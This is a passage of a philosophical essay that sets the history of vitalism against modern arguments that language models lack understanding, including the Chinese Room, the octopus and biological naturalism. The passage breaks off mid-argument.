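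Liebig could hold both views because chemists of the time distinguished *organic* substances, such as urea, from *organized* bodies, such as a leaf or a kidney. Ramberg reports that Timothy Lipman pointed this out in 1964 and that John Brooke came to much the same conclusion in 1968. A chemist could accept artificial urea and still think that only a vital force could build a kidney. The physiologist Johannes Müller instead doubted that urea was a true organic compound.

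The legend first appeared in print in the 1840s, in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry. Kopp wrote only that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic compounds. Later writers added that he had ended belief in a vital force, and in a popular history of 1931 Bernard Jaffe portrayed him as a crusader who tried again and again to refute vitalism until a miracle happened. Ramberg checked thirty-three American textbooks from 1922 to 1996 and found Wöhler's urea synthesis in thirty. He suggests that the story lasted because it gave organic chemistry a founder and a founding date, and placed its origin in Germany.

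Wöhler's synthesis of urea did have something to do with vitalism. He kept calling his urea "artificial", and Ramberg thinks he probably had the vital force in mind. Ramberg also mentions the possibility that chemists had already given up vitalism by 1828 and so saw no need to comment, though this is hard to reconcile with what Berzelius wrote in 1837. It took many syntheses, including Hermann Kolbe's of acetic acid in 1845, to refute the claim that chemists could not make organic compounds, and that claim was only one of the things vitalists believed.

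### Juice from dead yeast

Pasteur's claim that fermentation needs living cells was a better target for a single experiment. Several people tried to ferment sugar without any. In 1846 a Berlin chemist named Lüdersdorff crushed yeast with a glass roller, at an hour per gram, then added sugar and saw not one bubble of gas. Pasteur himself tried to extract an active substance from yeast and failed. (Chemists later found that yeast from one Paris brewery gave no active extract however they prepared it, so he may simply have used the wrong yeast.)

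In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897), Eduard Buchner reported that he had succeeded in fermenting sugar with juice extracted from yeast. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock, into a moist paste. He added water, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it in a hydraulic press at 400 to 500 atmospheres. After a second pressing he had half a litre of clear yellow juice. He and his brother had wanted such juice for medical research, and he noticed the fermentation after adding sugar as a preservative.

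When Buchner mixed the juice with an equal volume of strong sugar solution, carbon dioxide began to bubble off within an hour and continued for days. In two trials, he found 1.2 and 2.1 grams more alcohol than the yeast had originally contained. Like living brewer's yeast, the juice also fermented glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose.

Buchner addressed the obvious objection that some living cells had got into the juice. He saw none under the microscope, and the juice still fermented sugar after he passed it through a filter that holds back yeast cells and after he saturated it with chloroform. A few colonies of microorganisms grew when he cultured the liquid, but he argued that they were far too few to produce so much gas, and that the gas appeared too soon to have come from them.

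Some critics then proposed that the juice contained living fragments of the cells' contents. Buchner replied in his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation* (1907). The juice still fermented sugar after he dried it to a powder and dissolved it again. Toluene stopped living yeast from fermenting but did not stop the juice, although exposed fragments should have been more vulnerable than whole cells. Yeast that he dried and heated for hours at 110 °C never grew again but still fermented sugar vigorously. Any living fragments would have had to survive treatments that kill every known microorganism. Buchner concluded that a chemical substance, an enzyme he named zymase, caused the fermentation.

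Pasteur had been wrong to claim that only living organisms ferment sugar. But as far as anyone knew, only living cells made zymase, and Buchner could neither purify it nor say how it worked. The English chemists Arthur Harden and William Young had used a gelatine filter to separate the juice into two parts, which fermented sugar only when recombined. Buchner admitted that every step led to new complications. He also declared the old dispute a draw, because Pasteur's side had been right that microorganisms produce the ferment and the chemists had been right that it is a lifeless chemical. That was generous to Pasteur's side, which had lost on the point the experiment tested.

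Fermentation is also only one of the things yeast does. Yeast reproduces by budding, which nobody expected the juice to do, and Driesch announced his support for vitalism two years after Buchner's paper. In 1906 the physiologist Jacques Loeb warned more generally against treating problems "as beyond our reach because they have not yet found their solution", in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Jacques Loeb*. His warning fits fermentation, where fifty years of failed extractions had looked like evidence that there was nothing to extract, but it doesn't show that the next problem has a solution.

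### How a piece of an embryo makes a whole

Driesch asked a harder question, which was how almost any large enough piece of a young sea-urchin embryo can become a complete larva. Biologists took most of a century to answer it. Ghyslain Bolduc explains how they did so in a chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's *Vitalism and Its Legacy in Twentieth Century Life Sciences and Philosophy* (2023).

In 1915 the American zoologist Charles Child proposed that some regions of an embryo are more chemically active than others, and that this activity decreases with distance from them. A cell's fate would depend on its place in this gradient. A piece cut from the embryo would either keep a gradient in the old direction, adjusted to its new size, or form a new one.

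The German embryologist Hans Spemann and his colleagues moved tissue between newt embryos. When they swapped a piece that would have become nervous system with one that would have become gills, each developed to suit its new surroundings. But his assistant Hilde Mangold found that a piece from the upper lip of the blastopore, the opening where an embryo's outer cells begin to move inward, did not adapt. When she grafted it onto another embryo, it caused the tissue around it to form a second embryo, which showed that one group of cells can determine what its neighbours become.

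This left the question of how cells with the same inheritance become different. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed a model in which some genes regulate others, so every cell can carry the full set of genes but use only some of them, depending on the signals that reach it. Driesch had believed something close to this in 1894, while he was still a mechanist.

The developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert put these ideas together in 1969 with what he called the French flag problem. A line of cells has to form a flag, one third blue, one third white and one third red, however many cells there are and whichever ones an experimenter removes. This is Driesch's problem in one dimension, and Wolpert later credited Driesch with the idea that position specifies what a cell becomes. In Wolpert's solution, each cell first acquires a value that depends on its position, then responds to that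 value.

A simple way to supply the value is with a chemical that cells produce at one end of the tissue and break down at the other. Suppose its concentration is 1 at the first end and 0 at the second, and falls evenly in between. A cell at distance x from the first end of a piece of length L then has the concentration

c = 1 − x/L

In this example, every cell turns blue if c is above 2/3, red if it is below 1/3, and white otherwise. The strip of tissue is 100 units long, and any 60-unit piece must be able to form a whole. In the piece from 40 to 100, the cell at position 50 is 10 units from the first end, so c is about 0.83 and the cell turns blue. In the piece from 20 to 80, c is 0.5 and the same cell turns white. In the piece from 0 to 60, c is about 0.17 and it turns red. The cell follows the same rule each time, and each piece makes a complete flag.

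This strip of cells is a machine with identical parts, an idea Driesch thought absurd. His objection to chemical signals from the cut ends, that they would act independently, doesn't apply to the flag either, because the concentration at every point depends on both ends and on the distance between them. The whole pattern therefore shrinks with the piece.

The flag is a simplification. It leaves out how a cut edge becomes a new end, as it must in a real embryo. In many animals, biologists still don't know what supplies the positional value. They have a good example in the fruit fly, whose embryo contains a gradient of a protein called Bicoid from head to tail, with different genes becoming active at different points along it. Wolpert later said that his original theory had tried to do too much. But Driesch argued that no mechanism of any kind could do what an embryo does, and one possible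 mechanism is enough to refute that argument.

### A machine that copies itself

Driesch's second argument, from heredity, was that no machine could survive the repeated divisions that produce an animal's eggs. He mistakenly thought of reproduction as dividing up a single machine. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, so each new cell gets a complete set.

In 1900 it was still reasonable to doubt that any machine could copy itself. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on forever. *Is Life a Form of Computation?* by Agüera y Arcas describes how the mathematician John von Neumann got around this problem. Von Neumann's design is a pattern on a grid of cells, which all follow one rule and change state according to the states of their neighbours. Part of the pattern is a long tape of coded instructions. The rest reads the tape, carries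 out the instructions and copies them.

The regress disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways. It follows the tape's instructions to build a new machine. It also copies the tape square by square, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new machine. The tape therefore never has to describe itself. Cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

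Von Neumann worked on paper, and computers were too slow to run the design until 1994. The machine had 6,329 cells and a tape of another 145,315, and it needed 63 billion steps to print a working copy of itself. Nobody has built it physically, and a pattern on a grid doesn't have to find food or raw materials, which is much of what makes reproduction hard for an animal. But Driesch had made a claim about every imaginable machine, so one working design is enough to refute it.

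A program from 2020 resembles the sea urchin more closely. Alexander Mordvintsev, a colleague of Agüera y Arcas at Google, replaced the grid's simple rule with a small neural network, identical in every cell, that responds only to conditions nearby. He trained the cells to grow into a picture of a lizard, and the lizard could regrow its tail, limbs and head. Training gave the program this ability, so it does not explain how embryos came to have theirs. Agüera y Arcas does not discuss Driesch, but the program is a machine made of identical parts that restores itself after damage, which Driesch thought impossible.

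### Why entelechy explained nothing

Most biologists rejected entelechy before these answers came. In 1938 Spemann still described the development of Driesch's embryos as a real problem, but he looked for the solution in physical interactions between tissues. Was it reasonable to drop entelechy when nobody had a good replacement?

Several philosophers thought so, because in their view entelechy had never been an explanation. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the standard these philosophers had in mind in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. We can explain an eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon, and the same laws let us predict the next one.

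Suppose we explain why half of a sea-urchin embryo became a whole larva by saying that entelechy restored it. To deduce that result, we would need a law specifying when entelechy acts and what it does, for example how small a piece it can restore, or why it restores half a sea urchin but not half a comb jelly. Driesch had no such law. Rudolf Carnap made this objection in 1966, and Bohang Chen argues in Donohue and Wolfe's collection that it is the right reason to reject Driesch's vitalism. The usual objection, that entelechy is invisible or metaphysical, is weaker, because gravitational fields are invisible too, yet physicists can calculate their effects.

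Hempel and Oppenheim's standard is arguably too strict for biology, where many good explanations contain no general laws. A biochemist explains fermentation by naming the enzymes and describing what each does to the sugar. But a looser standard would still not make entelechy a good explanation. Harden and Young could take one ingredient out of yeast juice, watch fermentation stop, and put the ingredient back. Driesch had no comparable test, because he could not remove entelechy from anything. He more or less accepted this, and wrote in 1913 that vitalism had nothing to do with the progress of zoology as a pure science.

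The objection shows that people who cite entelechy have not explained anything, but it does not rule out that entelechy exists.

### Refuted, dropped or absorbed

Chemists' experiments refuted the vitalists' claims that only living things can make organic compounds and that only living cells can ferment sugar. Driesch's claims about what no machine could do also proved false, with counterexamples from theory and computing as well as the laboratory.

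No experiment has disproved the vital force. Biologists gradually explained fermentation, heredity and regeneration, at least in outline, and each explanation left less for a vital force to explain. A vitalist could still say that entelechy is present whenever a gene becomes active, and no result would contradict this. The same is true of Kelvin's principle, which was supposed to direct matter without supplying energy. Biologists stopped asking about these things because they no longer needed them to explain what organisms do. Driesch's entelechy was a partial exception, since most biologists lost interest in it well before Wolpert's French flag model. They already had partial explanations such as Child's and Spemann's, and entelechy had produced no results.

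Other vitalist ideas survive in ordinary biology in an altered form. Biologists now assume, as the physicians of Montpellier did, that organization matters, and they know that what a cell becomes depends on where it is. In the early twentieth century, some biologists called themselves organicists. They rejected vital forces but also denied that anyone could explain an organism from its parts studied separately. The philosopher Ernest Nagel observed in 1961 that many outstanding biologists who saw no merit in vitalism also doubted that biology was simply a branch of physics.

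Regulation, the ability of embryos to adjust to damage, has a similar history. Driesch was right to insist that a rigid clockwork could not adjust in this way. Biologists now explain regulation by signals between cells and by genes that control other genes.

They also accept that much of what organisms do is goal-directed, in the sense that an organism reaches the same end from many starting points and corrects for disturbances. Driesch thought this required an agent that held the goal and arranged matter to achieve it. But in the French flag model, any workable piece becomes a complete flag, although no cell contains a picture of one. Driesch would hardly have counted the acceptance of goal-directedness as a victory, since he cared most about the separate agent.

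### Crick's prophecy

By 1966 Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, thought the matter was settled. He told any remaining vitalists, "what everyone believed yesterday, and you believe today, only cranks will believe tomorrow". The embryologist C. H. Waddington criticized Crick's account of vitalism the following year. Crick was wrong that everyone used to believe in vitalism, since vitalists were a minority even in Driesch's time, but his prediction has held up well for vital forces.

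Donohue and Wolfe object to treating vitalism only as an error that biologists had to clear away, and several historians and philosophers think it helped research. Bolduc tests this for Driesch's vitalism by separating two ways it might have helped. It could have exposed the faults in mechanical theories or given biologists new ideas to work with.

He finds little evidence that vitalism exposed faults in the mechanical theories, because Driesch was still a mechanist when he did the experiments that undermined them. Vitalism does better as a source of ideas. No research program ever used entelechy, but in arguing for it Driesch stated the problem of what determines a cell's fate more exactly than anyone had before, by adding the size of the piece to the cell's position as a factor. Child presented his gradients as the mechanist's alternative to entelechy, and he thought the vitalists had at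 least faced "the real problem". Spemann and Wolpert worked on the same problem.

Bolduc's case seems sound, but he credits vitalism only with raising a good question. Driesch had already raised most of it in 1892, when he was still a mechanist and wrote that a cell's fate depends on its position in the whole. He might well have added that it also depends on the size of the piece without changing his philosophy.

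In 1985 Wolpert suggested that the E in Driesch's formula was the genetic program that every cell contains. Some theorists of biology complain that this "program" is as animistic as entelechy. But biologists can test what the program does by deleting a gene and seeing which part of the larva is missing.

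## Arguments that language models lack something understanding needs

Many in-principle skeptics make a *missing-ingredient argument*: understanding requires X, no language model has X, so no language model understands. Vitalists reasoned this way about life, with a vital force as X. But a mechanic who says that a car won't run without fuel reasons this way too, so an argument isn't wrong just because it has this form.

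Three questions help to distinguish arguments that identify a missing part, as a mechanic might, from vitalist ones. Does the argument specify the missing ingredient well enough for us to know what having it would involve? Can anyone test for that ingredient without first deciding whether the system understands? Would any performance, however good, count against the argument? These questions come from the history of vitalism, and people who argue that language models lack something do not use them as a set.

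Entelechy does badly on all three questions. Driesch mainly said what it was not, and nobody could detect it apart from its supposed effects or name a result that would count against it. But an argument can do well on these questions and still be wrong. Pasteur thought fermentation needed living cells, which anyone could look for under a microscope, and Buchner later produced fermentation with cell-free yeast juice.

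It can be reasonable to argue that no performance would show that a language model understands. A forged banknote is still forged however many shops accept it, because being genuine depends on who printed it, which we can investigate. An argument starts to look like vitalism when it also rules out every other kind of evidence.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind, the Chinese Room, is older than language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the American philosopher John Searle published it in 1980 to answer researchers who said their programs literally understood English sentences.

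Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in symbols. He finds their shapes in the book, follows the instructions and passes other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people have asked his favourite colour, and he has replied that it is blue but he also likes green a lot. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he thinks a computer following the same rules wouldn't either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

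He put the argument into steps in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

1. Programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols by rules that take no account of meaning (*syntax*).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (*semantics*).
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Philosophers call the property in step 2 *intentionality*, which means being about something, as a thought can be about the weather. Searle was attacking only the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He did not argue that machines can't think, since he considered the brain a machine, and he called it an open question whether only living things can think.

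Searle held that his argument applies to neural networks as well as rule books. He imagined a gym full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of one small part of a network, and pointed out that one person could do the same calculations one after another. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so someone who did one multiplication per parameter, at one per second, would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. Our intuitions about a man with a book may not tell us much about a calculation that long, although Searle could fairly reply that doing it faster wouldn't add any meaning.

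Hardly anyone disputes step 2. Most critics attack step 3, usually with the *systems reply*, which is that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he argued that since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, the system wouldn't either.

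This answer assumes that if anything in a person's head understands Chinese, the person does too, which isn't obvious. The man who has memorized the rules can answer a question in Chinese, but if we ask him in English what the question was, he has no idea. His two sets of abilities hardly interact, so they might belong to two different understanders. The philosopher David Cole gives a reversed example, in which each of his neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons together might still produce someone who understands English.

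In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote out a chess program that a person could follow by hand without knowing the game. If someone memorized it and beat us, we would probably say that something had played chess, even if the person didn't know what a bishop was. So the man's ignorance of Chinese in Searle's thought experiment is weaker evidence against understanding than Searle thought, though that doesn't show that the room understands.

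Searle had another argument for step 3. In the room, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, while someone at the window could take them for stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct. This argument is convincing for a handful of symbols but less so for a program that can discuss anything in Chinese, because a scheme for turning every such conversation into a sensible game of chess would have to determine most of the moves itself.

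Step 1 is true of a program on paper, but a running program is also a physical process in which some states cause others. Searle thought this didn't help his opponents, because symbols considered abstractly can't cause anything, and his opponents themselves said that the physics of the hardware was irrelevant. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, can reply that he left out a third possibility, the pattern of causes. That pattern can occur in different materials, but it is as physical as a chemical gradient in an embryo.

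Searle also argued that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and that running a program can't supply them. He thought a simulated brain would obviously not think, just as a simulated stomach does not digest pizza. But a simulated calculator really adds, as a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out, so we need to know whether understanding is more like digestion or addition. On a model-based or ability-based account with no further requirements, it is more like addition.

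Searle's causal powers do badly on all three questions. He mentions one specific process, in which a peptide makes neurons in the hypothalamus fire and causes some kinds of thirst. He names no comparable process for understanding. His phrase refers to whatever in brains produces minds, much as Driesch's E referred to whatever kept an embryo's proportions right. The only way to test a machine for an unnamed power is to decide whether the machine has a mind. Performance doesn't count as evidence either, since Searle says a computer that seems to understand "doesn't even get started".

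In these respects the causal powers resemble a vital force, but Searle expected them to be ordinary biochemistry that neuroscientists could discover, and he allowed that silicon might turn out to have them. Driesch, by contrast, denied that any physical process could do what he attributed to entelechy. Searle's steps 1 to 4 also don't mention causal powers. They are meant to rule out every program, and they depend on step 3, which he regarded as a logical truth. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared his room to a dark one in which someone waves a magnet, and objected that he was assuming what he had to prove.

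### The octopus

Searle's argument applies to every program. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument about what a system can learn from text.

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at noticing which words tend to go together. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. A may not notice during small talk. Then A writes that a bear is attacking, that there are some sticks lying around, and asks what to do. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a defence.

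The argument behind the story is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic expressions and what people use them to communicate, which concerns things outside language.
2. Text by itself contains only the expressions, or *form*.
3. No system can learn a relation if it has access to only one side of it.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected step 1 in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. We understand "justice" although we can't point to it, and "perpetual-motion machine" although none exists. On this view, a language model could have learned a good deal of meaning from text, and we would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has.

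A skeptic can reply that relations among concepts don't determine what the concepts are about. The octopus might know that coconuts grow on palms, contain milk and crack when they hit a rock, and still have no way to tell that coconuts are the brown things on the beach. This objection seems right, but it applies mainly to reference. The octopus would be right about quite a lot concerning coconuts, and it seems arbitrary to say that none of this is part of what the word means.

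Step 2 has problems too. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, object that people produce text as they live in the world, so the distribution of words in it partly reflects how people use them there. Similarly, someone who studied enough railway timetables could work out which stations were close together without a map. Durt and colleagues agree with Bender and Koller that text captures only part of the use of language, and does so imperfectly. But if text captures some of the meaning, step 4 is too strong.

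Bender and Koller also use the story to predict that a system without meaning will reveal its lack of understanding in an unfamiliar situation. When they gave A's message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model of the time, they judged that A would not have survived by following its advice. Current models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet is full of such advice, so the situation is not new to the models. That reply is fair, but it means the bear is no longer a good test, and the argument has to rely on its premises.

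It also applies only to systems trained on form alone, and Bender and Koller accepted that other kinds of data could supply meaning. *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* notes that language models can now process images and video, and can control robots. A photograph with the caption "a bear next to a stick" connects words to something other than words. Searle responded to a similar point in 1980, when critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera. He said that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. A language model does receive a photograph as numbers, but a brain receives it as nerve impulses, so coded input can't be enough to prevent a system from learning what words refer to.

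A photograph shows what a stick looks like but not what happens when someone waves it at a bear. Training on the results of actions can supply some of this missing information. Programming is the clearest case. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the text of programs could not learn what the programs do when they run. Developers now also have models write programs, run those programs, and adjust the models to write more of the kind that pass a set of tests. Whether a program passes depends on what it does, not on how closely it resembles other programs. This training therefore seems to supply what Bender and Koller said was missing for programming languages, but it does much less for a word like "grief". So a model's words may be well grounded for some subjects and poorly grounded for others, which fits the idea that understanding is always of something in particular.

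The octopus argument does much better on the three questions than Searle's causal powers. The ingredient is a connection between words and what people use them to talk about, and we can check whether a system's training included anything like it. The bear was meant as a test that a system without this connection would fail. In these ways the argument is more like Pasteur's claim about living cells than like entelechy. It would become more like entelechy if its defenders responded to each new kind of training by saying the connection still wasn't real, without saying what a real one would be.

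### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the source of the argument's most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot". The paper is mainly about the costs and harms of large models, such as the biases they learn from their training text. But it also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning.

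"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly extends the octopus thought experiment by explaining how readers respond to text. People automatically look for a speaker's intention behind fluent text, so they find one even when there is no speaker. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this in 1966 with his chat program ELIZA, and was surprised that such a simple program could create an illusion of understanding.

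This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot has understood us. But we would have the same feeling whether or not it had, so the feeling isn't evidence against understanding either. The claim that models work without any reference to meaning still depends on the octopus argument and shares its strengths and weaknesses. Because the claim is about training on text, it fits a model that has also learned from images and tested programs less well than it fitted the models of 2021.

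### The empty glove

Durt and colleagues agree that language models do not understand, but they don't think the older arguments prove it. If producing sensible language really required understanding, they point out, the success of language models would be evidence that the models understand. They also say that they are not looking for anything unique to humans that a computer could never replicate. Their argument is about explanation:

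1. We should credit a system with understanding only if that is the best explanation of what it produces.
2. The patterns in human language use explain a language model's output better.
3. So we should not credit language models with understanding.

They compare language to a glove that has taken the shape of the many hands that have used it. A speaker puts a living hand into the glove. A language model moves the empty glove electronically, and we think we see a hand because the glove has kept its shape.

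This works well for their main examples. They asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, and it wrote that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. It had not lived through the pandemic, but many people who had must have written similar things. Google's LaMDA told an engineer that it had a very deep fear of being shut down, and he came to believe that it was sentient. Fiction has portrayed computers with this fear since at least the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a system that reproduces common patterns of text could easily produce such a statement.

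Durt and colleagues say that we can explain a language model's output without adding understanding, much as biologists found that they could explain development without adding entelechy. Their argument is therefore not vitalist but, if anything, mechanist.

Step 2 is harder to defend for other kinds of output. A correct solution to a new mathematics problem is not a cliché, and attributing it to "patterns" explains little until someone says which patterns the language model used and how. Those patterns might include an accurate internal model of the problem. On a model-based account of understanding, patterns and understanding would then be compatible explanations.

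Durt's likely reply is in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, which says that understanding a text means placing it in the broader context of human language use. Language models don't do this by themselves, although the patterns they have learned can make up for a lot of the missing context. This reply comes closer to naming a missing ingredient, but it leaves unclear how much context a system would have to take into account and how we would know that it had done so "by itself".

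Durt and colleagues think that passing some version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, would explain nothing. But their argument is still open to evidence, because they claim to have the better explanation of what models do, and someone could find an even better one by looking inside the models.

### Agency and self-manufacture

The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich published a story in 1961 that anticipates Searle's gym. About 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking itself, which is "a higher form of motion of living matter".

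Some skeptics now defend a similar view on biological grounds. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues mainly about agency and general intelligence, but includes understanding among the things that today's kind of AI cannot achieve. Applied to understanding, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system can understand its world only if some things in it are relevant to the system, and nothing is relevant to a system without goals of its own.
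2. Only a system that manufactures and maintains itself has goals of its own.
3. No algorithm manufactures itself.
4. So no algorithm understands.

The biological term for self-manufacture is *autopoiesis*. A living cell uses enzymes to read its genes and make proteins, including more enzymes. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right chemical conditions. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, which it also made. Each process depends on the others, and together they keep the cell going. Jaeger thinks this gives even a bacterium the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it, and that nutrients and toxins therefore matter to it even though it has no thoughts about them.

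Jaeger thinks algorithms are different because people supply their goals, their data and the hardware they run on. We can store, delete and reload a program, and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. A robot body wouldn't help, because people would also have to supply its sensors, its motors and the rules for using them.

Jaeger does not believe in vital forces. He says that living things contain the same chemical elements as everything else and obey the same physical laws, but differ in how their processes are organized. This view is closer to that of the early twentieth-century organicists than to Driesch's.

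The obvious objection to step 3 is that von Neumann designed a machine that copies itself. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-manufacture, but such a program makes only a pattern in a computer's memory, not the computer itself. The distinction is reasonable, and ChatGPT clearly does not build its own chips.

Step 2 is more doubtful. Organisms got their drive to survive from natural selection, so in a sense that drive also came from outside. Jaeger could reply that an organism's goals are now part of its own organization, wherever they came from. But training changes a network's organization too, so he needs a further reason to say that a goal acquired in training could never belong to the network.

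Step 1 is the weakest part of the argument. A translator has to work out what matters to a client, and a defence lawyer has to work out which facts help the accused. Both need to know the other person's goals, but not their own. Durt and colleagues observe that language models often seem to know which facts are relevant, at least in a practical sense. Jaeger could reply that the translator and the lawyer learned what relevance is by being alive themselves. They may have, but that would explain how people acquire the ability, not what it consists of.

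Jaeger clearly specifies his ingredient, and we can test for it by checking whether a system makes its own parts. His position on performance is less clear. He lists seven features of general intelligence and says that algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent a problem. He also says that a purely syntactic system has no double-entendres. If he means that a language model could not recognize a pun, he is wrong, because models can explain puns. But Jaeger can also call any such success "mimicry", and then no performance would count against his view.

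Self-manufacture is not much like a vital force, but Jaeger sometimes generalizes, as Driesch did, from known machines to all possible machines. He often claims only that true agency is extremely unlikely in the current framework of AI research. Elsewhere he writes that a language model will never set its own goals, partly because he defines an algorithm as something whose task comes from outside.

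### If understanding requires experience

Other biological arguments are about consciousness, and they matter here only if understanding requires experience. Searle came to connect the two closely, and in 2010 he said the Chinese room showed that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion. Someone could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness.

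Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, argues that there can be no meaning without consciousness, while granting that human feedback in training solves part of the grounding problem. The argument has some appeal, because when we read a familiar language the words seem to mean something to us, and the man in the Chinese room has no such experience. But the feeling of understanding is unreliable. Most students have felt that a proof was completely clear and then been unable to do the first exercise. Someone who thinks that experience is essential can reply that this feeling is not the relevant experience, and that only a conscious being can mean anything. That may be true, but it then needs an argument that doesn't rely on the feeling.

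If understanding requires experience, a computer can understand only if it can have experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computers are unlikely to have them in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a journal article from September 2026. Seth uses *biological naturalism* to mean the view that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

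Seth mainly argues that brains don't have a separate layer of software. Some neurons apparently fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals inside them, so we can't neatly separate their signals from the work of staying alive. Seth also thinks perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what causes its sensory signals, including signals from inside the body, and that organisms make these guesses largely to regulate themselves and survive. He traces this process down to autopoiesis, the way single cells continually produce and maintain themselves.

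Not everyone who shares Seth's general view accepts these details. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological approach but thinks the emphasis on prediction is probably mistaken. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner observes that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

Seth does not extend the argument to intelligence, which he treats as a matter of what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may be intelligence. He says that computers really do play chess, or a version of it, "even if they lack a humanlike understanding of the game". Someone could therefore accept all of Seth's claims about consciousness and still hold that a language model understands, provided they define understanding by abilities.

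The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a useful way to examine such arguments in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), a post from October. They all have two steps:

1. X is a biological property that standard AI systems can't have.
2. X is necessary for consciousness.

Authors propose different properties as X. Seth proposes autopoiesis, and others propose metabolism or a certain kind of integrated evaluation, in which things are good or bad for the system itself. Schwitzgebel doubts both steps in each case.

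Schwitzgebel challenges the first step by imagining a solar-powered robot that looks for sunlight, monitors its parts for defects, and orders and installs snap-together replacements. It regenerates its own components and maintains a boundary, so it seems to meet the definition of autopoiesis. Seth replies that the robot depends on ready-made parts. But people also depend on food for the amino acids and vitamins they can't make themselves. Schwitzgebel concludes that being biological is a matter of degree, and that some machines could be "semi-biological". Seth partly agrees. He says that a robot that made its own components from basic materials would be much closer to a living thing than any existing machine.

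The second step is the bigger problem. Even if only organisms were autopoietic, it wouldn't follow that consciousness requires autopoiesis. Schwitzgebel finds this requirement plausible enough to take seriously but says that nobody has defended it rigorously. He does not discuss understanding, but Jaeger's argument has the same structure and the same gap. Jaeger says more about why autopoiesis should matter, connecting it to goals and relevance, but he doesn't show that a system has to make its own parts in order to understand, say, how objects fall.

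A skeptic can avoid this gap by saying that the missing ingredient is experience itself and not the biology behind it, but then it is much harder to check whether a machine has it. Seth defines consciousness in the usual way, as there being something it is like to be a system, and acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what would be sufficient for it. He also thinks making machines smarter won't automatically make them conscious, so good performance wouldn't settle whether a machine is conscious. Experience therefore does about as badly as a vital force on the second and third questions, though each of us has much better evidence that experience exists.

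## Whether the case of life answers the skeptic

Skeptics who say that language models lack some ingredient of understanding often rely on a strong intuition that what the models do have could not be enough. Many people once had the same intuition about living things, and philosophers disagree about whether that history should make us trust it less. Most of these philosophers were arguing about consciousness or about minds in general, so applying their arguments to understanding takes a further step.

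### The luminous room

Searle's Chinese room argument depends on the step that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. In January 1990 Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, challenged that step with an argument of the same form whose conclusion we know to be false. They imagined a critic attacking James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion, made in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

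1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

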